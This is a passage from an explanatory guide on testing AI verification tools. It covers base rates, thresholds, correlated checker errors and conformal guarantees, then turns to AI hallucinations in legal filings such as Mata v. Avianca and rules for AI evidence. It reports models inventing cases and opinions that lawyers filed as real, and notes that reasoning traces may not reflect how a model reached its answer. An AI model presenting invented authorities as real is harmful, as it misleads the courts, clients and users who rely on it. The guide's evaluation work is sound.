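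The checkers were also tested on 341 citations that ChatGPT had written. Sonnet 4.6 caught 86.5% of the bad citations overall. It flagged 96% of the plausible invented papers but only 18% of the real papers listed with the wrong authors, although there were only about a dozen of those. It caught 94% of the bad citations from GPT-3.5 and 58% of those from GPT-4, whose errors were subtler. A tool that passes a test on an old model's output may therefore do much worse on a new model's.

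The first step should also define what counts as one item. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored the same detector output against labels that marked characters, words, names or sentences, and its score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the label type.

### Planted errors and real ones

Real faults can be very rare. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. A tool that never flagged anything would be 98.3% accurate on that set.

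Planted errors can make up for a shortage of real ones, but they can be much easier to find. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) asked models to locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source. When set to catch 95% of faulty answers, the detectors raised no false alarms if the faulty answers had been swapped in from other questions, but they flagged every correct answer if ChatGPT had written the faulty ones.

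The gap was smaller for citations. Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 91.6% on the main HALLMARK set, where most faults are planted, to 86.5% on the ChatGPT citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50.0% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.1's barely changed. A wrong author looks much the same whether a researcher or a model put it there, whereas a swapped answer looks nothing like a model's usual mistake.

*DetailVerifyBench* suggests that planted errors can rank tools correctly even when the scores are too high, so they are safer for choosing between two tools than for predicting how many faults the better one will miss. *OptArgus* (2026), a test for errors in mathematical models of planning problems, uses three sets: clean cases, cases with one planted error, and cases with errors that AI models actually made. A buyer who tests a tool on all three kinds can see how far recall drops on the third.

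### The base rate

Suppose the journal's tool has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 citations.

| | 5% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty citations | 50 | 10 |
| Caught | 45 | 9 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 48 | about 50 |
| Precision | 49% | 15% |

At a 5% base rate, about half the flags are wrong. At 1%, more than five in six are wrong, although nothing about the tool has changed. The number of false alarms hardly moves because nearly all the citations are good in both cases. For recall R, false alarm rate F and base rate b,

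precision = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b))

To reach 50% precision at a 1% base rate, this tool would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9%.

A precision figure from a vendor's test is therefore useless without the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector with a precision of 100% on one collection and 91% on another. Genuine cases made up at least 82% of both collections. On a third collection, where they made up only 10.5%, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted.

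Kim and colleagues applied the same formula to their citation checkers.

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at 5% faulty | Precision at 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 33.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

They call a 2% base rate realistic for a conference, but it could easily be too high for invented citations. The company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. That is 1.1% of papers, and the share of citations is lower still because each paper has many. At a 0.5% base rate, Opus 4.7's precision would be 2.9%.

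### How many cases a test needs

If a tool catches all of 300 independent faulty items, the tester can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is at most about 1%. This is because a tool that passes a share m of faulty items has a (1 − m)³⁰⁰ chance of catching all 300, and that chance is 5% when m is about 1%. For n faulty items with no misses, the upper limit at the same confidence level is approximately 3/n.

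Even a few misses quickly raise the upper bound on the true miss rate. Three misses in 300 is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

The test needs 300 faulty items, not just 300 items. A tool that caught all 20 of the real faults in *HalluPeer* could still have a false acceptance rate of up to 14%. At *HalluPeer*'s rate of real faults, testers would have to read over 17,000 reviews to find 300, so most resort to planting faults.

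Reporting results by fault type takes even more cases. If a tester divides 300 faulty items equally among eight types and the tool misses none, the upper bound on the miss rate for each type is still about 8%. It makes sense to draw most of the sample from the most harmful types.

The test set also needs enough good items to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. If the tool flags 15 of 300 good citations, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. If 1% of citations are bad and the tool catches 90% of them, its precision would be 23% at a 3% false alarm rate and 10% at an 8% rate.

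All these figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble those in actual use. Thirty errors that one person planted in the same way in the same document provide much less evidence than thirty independent errors.

### Setting the threshold

Many tools flag items that score above a threshold, and lowering it catches more faults but raises more false alarms.

Accuracy at the default threshold can be a bad guide to which tool to buy. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for unsafe text and for answers not supported by their source documents. Each detector either gave its verdict directly or wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers measured accuracy at the default threshold, then measured recall with the threshold set so that each detector flagged at most 1% of good items. The table gives three of the results for unsupported answers.

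| Detector | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Reasoning improved accuracy but reduced recall under the strict limit every time. Recall fell because reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes, including the scores of wrong verdicts, and no threshold can separate mistakes from correct flags when both have the same extreme scores. In one example, a detector checking a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI first gave it a 9% chance of being unsafe. After its reasoning strayed to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, it raised that to 99%.

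Reasoning sometimes helped. On questions about Covid research, it raised QwQ-32B's recall under the limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked best overall for that model, with 86.0% accuracy and 58.0% recall. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number was a poor substitute for reading its token probabilities, and gave zero recall at 1% false alarms on several sets of unsafe text. These are fairly small open models, and the tasks did not include finding an invalid step in a long argument, so a buyer should repeat the comparison instead of assuming that reasoning hurts.

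The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. At its default threshold, Lynx-8B with reasoning had 82.9% recall and a 17.3% false alarm rate. On 1,000 answers of which 50 are faulty, it would catch about 41 and raise 164 false alarms. The direct version at the strict threshold would catch about 23 and raise about 10. The looser setting therefore catches 18 more faulty answers but raises about 155 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true of an invented case in a court filing, but probably not of a mistyped year in a reading list.

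The threshold also has to be set using cases like those the tool will check once deployed. *HalluScan* (2026) found that small models' answers were wrong 93% of the time on one set of questions and 2.5% on another. A threshold that suits the first set will probably fail on the second. Detectors that read a model's internal signals also need data from the domain where they will be used. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), one such detector did worse than chance in some new domains until it was retrained on labeled examples from those domains.

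### Two checks that each miss 10%

Two tools that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) only if their errors are independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the faults and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

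Two checks that each miss 10% of errors jointly miss 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.26, they jointly miss 3.3%. With ρ = 0.39, the highest figure Hossain and colleagues give for two judges that differed only in their random training seed, they miss 4.5%. With ρ = 1, the second check adds nothing and they miss 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and trained probes on the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than whether they came from different families. A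 tester can measure this overlap directly by running both tools on the same faulty items and counting those that both accept.

A verifier's test results also depend on which model wrote the text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A fair test therefore runs the verifier on text from the model whose work it will check.

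Voting doesn't get around this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel and one whose models make errors independently, even with access to the correct answers.

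False alarms also depend on the rule for combining checks. Kim and colleagues looked up each reference in three databases, then compared three rules for combining the same results.

| Rule | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the paper | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

None of these options is attractive. Gaps in the databases cause the false alarms under the first rule, and a title lookup can't catch a real paper with the wrong authors. A two-stage design did far better. In the first stage, a program that also compares authors, venues and other details settled 882 of 1,119 references and passed the 237 uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall was 99.0% and the false alarm rate was 3.7%. The researchers built the program alongside the test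 and treat this result as an upper limit, so buyers should expect worse results elsewhere.

### Tools that can abstain

A tool that can answer "uncertain" can pass hard cases to a person, but this option makes its scores easy to misread. Kim and colleagues' own program gave a verdict on 86% of the references, with a recall of 99.2% on those. Over the whole set, recall is 82.0% and the false alarm rate 5.1% if the user treats every uncertain reference as good, or 98.7% and 14.0% if the user flags them all. All three sets of figures describe the same run, so a buyer should ask for all of them and for the share of cases the tool marked uncertain.

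Promises about error rates can be similarly misleading. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system answers and is wrong from the chance that it is wrong when it answers. Suppose a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Its error rate is only 5% across all questions, but 50% among the answers it gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the second rate, which users normally care about.

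### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examine a version that removes doubtful claims from an answer:

1. Collect answers to n questions, split each answer into claims and label every claim as true or false.
2. Score each claim, with a higher score meaning more confidence that it is true.
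3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims above it.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In use, delete every claim that doesn't score above this threshold.

With 99 questions and α = 10%, the user takes the 90th threshold. This guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that all the claims left in a new answer are true.

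To prove this, suppose we find the new answer's own threshold as in step 3 and rank it with the other 99. If the new question is like the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case all the surviving claims are true. A stricter guarantee needs more labeled questions, and for α = 1%, anyone with fewer than 99 would have to delete every claim.

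This assumption, called exchangeability, is that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. It holds when all the cases are randomly sampled from the same stream, but not when the labelled cases are last year's contract questions and the new one is a tax question from this year.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases, so the tool could do better than 90% on easy questions and much worse on hard ones. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. An empty answer counts as fully true, and Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often left little or nothing of use. Conformal thresholds can similarly guarantee recall, but a tool can meet that guarantee by flagging everything.

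The assumption fails easily. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied those thresholds to answers from a small Qwen model, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model the same. They varied only the temperature, which controls how spread out the model's probabilities are, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Conformal prediction should have produced a set of answer options that contained the right one 90% of the time. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over eight small models on one test. With mismatched settings, the average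 was 63.9% and the worst case 50.8%. They chose that mismatch to illustrate the problem, and others did little harm or made the sets too cautious. But a provider may change such a setting without the customer ever learning of it.

One remedy is to list the possible settings, find a threshold for each, and use the most cautious threshold. The guarantee then holds for every listed setting, but the output is less useful.

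The claims in an argument also depend on one another, so deleting step 2 of a proof and keeping step 3 can leave a true statement with nothing to support it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard called coherent factuality, under which the remaining steps must still form a proper argument. The standard's guarantee requires a correct map of the dependencies between steps, which a new argument doesn't include.

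### Comparing the tool with current practice

Low precision can be acceptable, depending on what the tool replaces. If 2% of 1,000 citations are faulty, Opus 4.7, at the rates in the earlier table, would raise about 169 flags and catch 18 of the 20 faults. At five minutes per citation, checking the flags would take 14 hours, whereas checking every citation would take 83. An office that already checks every citation would save 69 hours but miss about two faults it might have caught, while an office that checks none would spend 14 more hours to catch 18 faults. With GPT-5.1, checking the flags would take 35 hours and catch slightly fewer faults, so Opus 4.7 is the better choice for this job.

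The comparison should include cheap alternatives, such as looking up each paper's DOI (a standard identifier), which is free. DOI lookup found only 21.8% of the faults, but it raised so few false alarms that its precision at a 2% base rate was 9.4%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

The test should also include the person who will use the tool. Suppose the tool flags 90% of faults and a reviewer recognises 80% of the correct flags as real faults. Together they catch 72% of the faults. If the same reviewer used to catch 75% by reading everything, the new process catches slightly fewer faults, although it may be faster. The reviewer may also pay less attention to unflagged text. To measure these effects, an office can randomly assign documents to be reviewed with or without the tool, plant the same kinds of error in both groups, and compare the faults that remain, the good items wrongly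 rejected and the time spent. No reviewer should see the same document twice.

### Retesting after an update

Kim and colleagues ran the same two models through the same service in May and again in September 2026. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 12.7% to 16.1%. The model with the higher F1 score in May had the lower one in September. An office that approved Opus 4.7 in May would have had about twice as many false alarms by September, even if it had changed nothing.

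The databases a tool relies on can also change. During the study, one database rejected every request made with the researchers' key, and another began to require a key. A tool that treats a failed lookup as "no such paper" will then flag good citations. Even a tool that stays the same can raise more false alarms as new papers appear. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data, compared with 41.1% on older papers.

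Users should retest a verification tool whenever its model, prompt, threshold, settings or databases change, or when the model that writes the text changes. Scheduled retests are still necessary because a provider may not announce changes. Reusing some old cases shows whether the tool has changed, and adding recent ones shows whether it still suits the work. The old cases should stay private because a model trained on them will do better on them than on other cases.

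### Monitoring in use

Reviewers who examine only flagged items can estimate precision but can't find the faults the tool missed. They also need to check a random sample of passed items. If they find no faults in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of passed items are faulty. But that 1% can still be a substantial share of all the faults. In the example with 50 faulty citations in 1,000, the tool passes just over 900. If 1% of those were faulty, it would miss about nine faults for every 45 it caught.

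The share of items a tool flags is not an estimate of the base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a judge's raw figures using cases that people have also labelled. For a tool that flags a share f of all items, the correction is

b = (f − F) / (R − F)

If the journal's tool flags 9% of citations, the estimated base rate is (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 4.7%. If its false alarm rate has risen from 5% to 7% unnoticed, the true base rate is only about 2.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, and that labels collected for one model may not be valid for another.

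Gorbett and colleagues apply the reversal test to two tools at once, without needing labels. Each tool judges a claim and its opposite in separate requests. If both tools accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for their shared error rate. The true rate can be much higher, because the test misses cases where both tools accept the false claim and reject the true one. A rising rate is a reason to investigate, but the tools may still be unsound if the rate is zero.

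### Where published evaluations fall short

Few published tests would satisfy the procedure above. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples (the cases easiest to get). These figures cover language-model tests in general, so the figures for tests of verifiers could differ.

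Test sets for verifiers often contain a much higher share of faulty items than ordinary documents do. At least half of the items in HALLMARK's main sets are faulty, as are at least half of the legal briefs in LePhantomCite. Such sets are a sensible way to measure recall, but a verifier's precision will be lower on ordinary documents than on these sets. Large audits of published papers often allow an estimate of precision but not recall. Kim and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers whose validation sample had this limitation, so the number of bad citations it missed is unknown.

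Tests that include the user are less common, and results for a fixed version of a tool are hard to find. Even in HALLMARK, most model names refer to whatever version the provider currently serves, so nobody can rerun the experiment exactly.

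## Use in legal work

In 2023, two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

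Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because of what they did after the first warning. The copies of the fake opinions seemed to confirm the citations but came from the same source.

This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that legal researcher Damien Charlotin began building in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court.

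### What the database counts

Charlotin's database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two-thirds of the cases listed in October were from the United States, according to Vaquill's figures. The database's coverage is strongest there because court records are easier to get.

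Charlotin includes cases in which a court or tribunal finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. Most entries involve fake citations, but one is about a Brazilian lawyer who was fined two months before *Mata* for a filing that included a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

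It can also be impossible to tell whether AI was responsible. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, but denied using generative AI for that part and could not explain where the cases came from. The court did not settle the question. A different tracker, run by the company Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident anyway, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out.

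Recorded cases seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which may be right, but cases also reach the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. In mid-December 2025, the database had only 690. Some of the other 254 date from the last two weeks of that year, but most were probably older cases that Charlotin had not yet found. The counts for recent quarters will likely grow too, so the real decline could be much smaller.

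Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented more than a GPT-4o release from the year before, although they did not test any model newer than GPT-5.1.

In Britain, a barrister's tracker of AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Most people involved in such cases there have no lawyer, but a senior Crown prosecutor also recently cited a nonexistent precedent. The precedent apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). An internet search can therefore turn up invented cases even for someone who doesn't use a chatbot.

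### Real cases with false holdings

Courts notice invented cases because the opposing lawyer can easily look up the citation, find nothing and tell the judge. Showing that a real case doesn't support a claim is harder, because someone has to read the case and argue about what it means. Lawyers were stretching precedents long before ChatGPT, so a model's misreading can pass for ordinary advocacy. An argument that overlooks an issue usually loses without giving the judge a reason to ask who wrote it. The database is therefore a poor guide to which of these faults is most common.

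*Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware, shows how a false claim can survive a correction. The plaintiffs' brief cited only real cases, but the defendants told the court that it contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used AI to revise the brief and had not verified its citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

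A tool that searches each opinion for the quoted words would have flagged the first version but passed the second, which no longer contained a quotation to search for.

A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee filed a brief without verifying the citations himself, after a junior attorney and a paralegal had checked them. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because it had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute, so winning a case does not show that a brief was sound.

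### Commercial research tools

Commercial legal research tools usually rely on retrieval, which should prevent most invented cases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers. These included citations to real sources that did not support the answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) repeats those figures as evidence that such systems still hallucinate, and cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example.

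The figures describe products from 2024, so they are a poor estimate for products a firm would buy today, but the vendor should have to show what has changed. AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that the people caught with hallucinations had most often used chatbots. That could mean that research tools are safer, that more people use chatbots, or that research tools make errors that courts are less likely to notice.

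Newer tests such as LePhantomCite, which uses legal briefs with planted errors, measure how well AI agents check citations. Checking citations is a different task from answering research questions, so a buyer can't learn from the results how often a current research tool gives a wrong answer.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the result

A legal argument can fail because a step is wrong or because it omits the issue that decides the case. An omission is hard to find by reading the argument, since every sentence in it may be true.

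LEGIT, a dataset of 24,000 instances made from court judgments, represents each judgment as a tree of the parties' opposing arguments on each issue and the court's conclusions. It scores a model's reasoning separately for coverage (how many of the issues it addresses) and correctness (whether it reaches the right conclusions on them). Models had serious trouble with both. Training a model on these scores made its conclusions more accurate but reduced the number of issues it covered. A buyer who measures only the errors in what a tool writes could therefore choose one that covers fewer issues.

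#### The Japanese bar exam

In the written part of Japan's bar exam, candidates identify the legal issues in a long story and argue them. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 of these questions to three models and had law faculty mark the 189 answers. Some prompts contained only the question, while others added sample answers and the relevant statutes.

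The average mark was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, anything below 25 is an automatic fail. The table also shows the share of references to laws and precedents that were false.

| Model | Mark, question only | Mark, with samples and statutes | False references, question only | False references, with samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 34.7% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 37.1 | 14.6% | 5.1% |
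| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 17.6 | 11.7% | 10.2% |

A model's rate of false references was a poor guide to the quality of its arguments. GPT-4o had a much lower rate than o3 but got far lower marks. One reason is that it rarely cited anything. Its question-only answers contained 103 references, while o3's contained 681. Giving o3 the extra material cut its rate of false references by about a third but added less than a point to its mark.

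The experts' comments are consistent with this. Supplying the statutes as well as the sample answers cut complaints about missing or wrong statutes from 11 of 32 commented answers to 6 of 36. Complaints about how the law was applied to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

References to precedents were the least accurate. Across all the answers, 66.9% of them were false, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. A model that reliably quotes the civil code may still make up the cases that interpret it.

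All three models are old, and the newest, o3, came out in April 2025. Current models would very likely do better, so the marks don't show how well they would perform. Only one professor marked each subject, so low marks could mean either that the subject was hard or that the professor was harsh.

#### Free speech cases in Strasbourg

A more recent model gets the form of a legal argument right almost every time. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to write an assessment of each case and predict whether the court found a violation. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the court's own.

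The court asks, in four steps, whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate to that aim. GPT-5.4 included nearly all the steps even when the prompt did not describe them.

GPT-5.4's predictions were much less impressive. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always predicting a violation would score 77%. GPT-5.4 also scored 77% with instructions written by a legal expert, and got one more case right without them, scoring 82%.

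The students nevertheless rated the reasoning higher when the model had the expert's instructions. Their average score for how fully it covered each step rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. Ranking the prompts by predictions would have favoured the one that produced the weakest reasoning.

Raina and colleagues describe the analyses as complete in structure but shallow in substance. Their judgment is harsher than one would expect from an average of 4.45. The references to the facts partly support their judgment, because the paragraphs the model relied on matched the court's only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.51 to 0.53).

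The test was also easier than legal practice because the model had two things that a lawyer with a new client lacks. The first was a set of facts taken from the judgments, so the court had already decided what mattered and what to believe. The second was a list of the precedents that the court cited, which the model only had to put in the right places.

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the same kind of assessments as the students. On average, the models ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did, but their individual ratings agreed only weakly with the students' ratings. Model judges might therefore help a developer choose between prompts but be a bad way to decide whether to trust a particular argument.

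Lawyers can check only the model's written argument, not its private reasoning. OpenAI charged for thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning per case but returned at most a short summary, which was often empty.

GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and the evaluation covered only 22 cases about one article of one convention. The gap between reasoning and results is better supported than any individual score.

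#### Telling two cases apart

Much of common law argument consists of distinguishing precedents. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) breaks this into three tasks: finding a difference between two cases, working out which side it supports, and deciding whether it matters given everything else.

Suppose a company won an earlier trade secrets case because its employees had signed confidentiality agreements. In a new case, a second company's employees signed nothing, which favours the defendant. But this difference may carry little weight if the second company kept its designs in a locked room and encrypted the files, because those steps also protected its secret.

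The models did well at spotting differences. Their accuracy was 65% to 92% on the second task but only 11% to 34% on the third, which combines the earlier steps. These were reasoning models from 2025, and the newest ones may have closed much of the gap. The drop is still a reason to test tools on the harder tasks, because a vendor's demonstration that a tool finds the differences between two cases doesn't show that it can do the rest of the analysis.

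### What courts and bar bodies require

Lawyers have to check their authorities whether or not they use AI. The Nebraska court restated this duty in *State v. Smith*, and because of it, the uncertain origin of the fake citations didn't excuse the lawyer. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, then referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies the existing duty of competence to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much of its output they must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules.

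Some courts require explicit verification of citations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one southern state's court rules, under which filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This would cover all the citation problems in *Mata*. It may not cover a correctly quoted rule that doesn't apply to the case, such as the 30-day appeal deadline when the opponent is a federal agency, so a lawyer could sign the verification honestly and still mislead the court.

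The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan any standing orders on AI, but one of its judges warned in June 2026 that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq.

Sanctions vary widely. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The lawyer had relied on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

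Lawyers who file AI errors get into trouble mainly for covering them up. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who filed invented quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

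Courts also have to decide when AI output can be evidence. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, US federal rules already require the expert's methods to be reliable, but there is a gap when no expert is involved. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), notes that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

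Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert witness, but it has stalled. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the text and decided not to send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

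Some commenters told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors and others already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bellin would use the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks hearsay is a bad fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with a program.

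Even if the revised draft never becomes law, its notes are useful as a short acceptance test. A court would ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court would usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can show, through validation studies or similar evidence, that the error rate is low.

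Disclosing a model's reasoning trace should not count as explaining its answer, since the trace may not reflect how the model reached it. "Low rate of error" is also too vague, because a face recognition system could have a low overall error rate and still have a false match rate that no defendant should accept.

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for recordings and documents that someone claims were fabricated by AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it was still an unapproved working draft when the committee met on 15 October 2026. In a survey answered by 931 federal judges, only 15 reported that someone had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

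Neither draft applies to briefs, because evidence rules govern what a judge or jury may treat as proof of the facts, and a brief is argument about the law. Courts instead rely on the lawyer's signature on the brief.

### An acceptance test for a brief checker

A firm that wants to buy a tool to flag faults in draft briefs before filing can use the six-step test described earlier. It first has to list the faults and work out who is harmed when the tool misses each one.

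| Fault | A planted example | Who bears a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A plausible name with a volume and page that lead nowhere | The lawyer who signed; the client, if the court strikes the argument |
| False quotation | A few changed words inside real quotation marks | The lawyer who signed; the opponent, who has to expose it |
| Real case, false holding | A false quotation with its quotation marks removed, as in *Leiske* | The client, whose argument may collapse; the opponent |
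| Rule that does not apply | The 30-day appeal deadline in a case against a federal agency | The client, who may take bad advice or abandon an appeal |
| Missing issue or contrary case | A sound brief with its discussion of the leading contrary case deleted | The client; the judge, who gets an incomplete account |
| Smuggled premise | "Courts have long held", with no court named | The client, if the opponent denies the premise |
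| Wrong page | Page 514 changed to 511 | Court staff and the opponent, who lose time |

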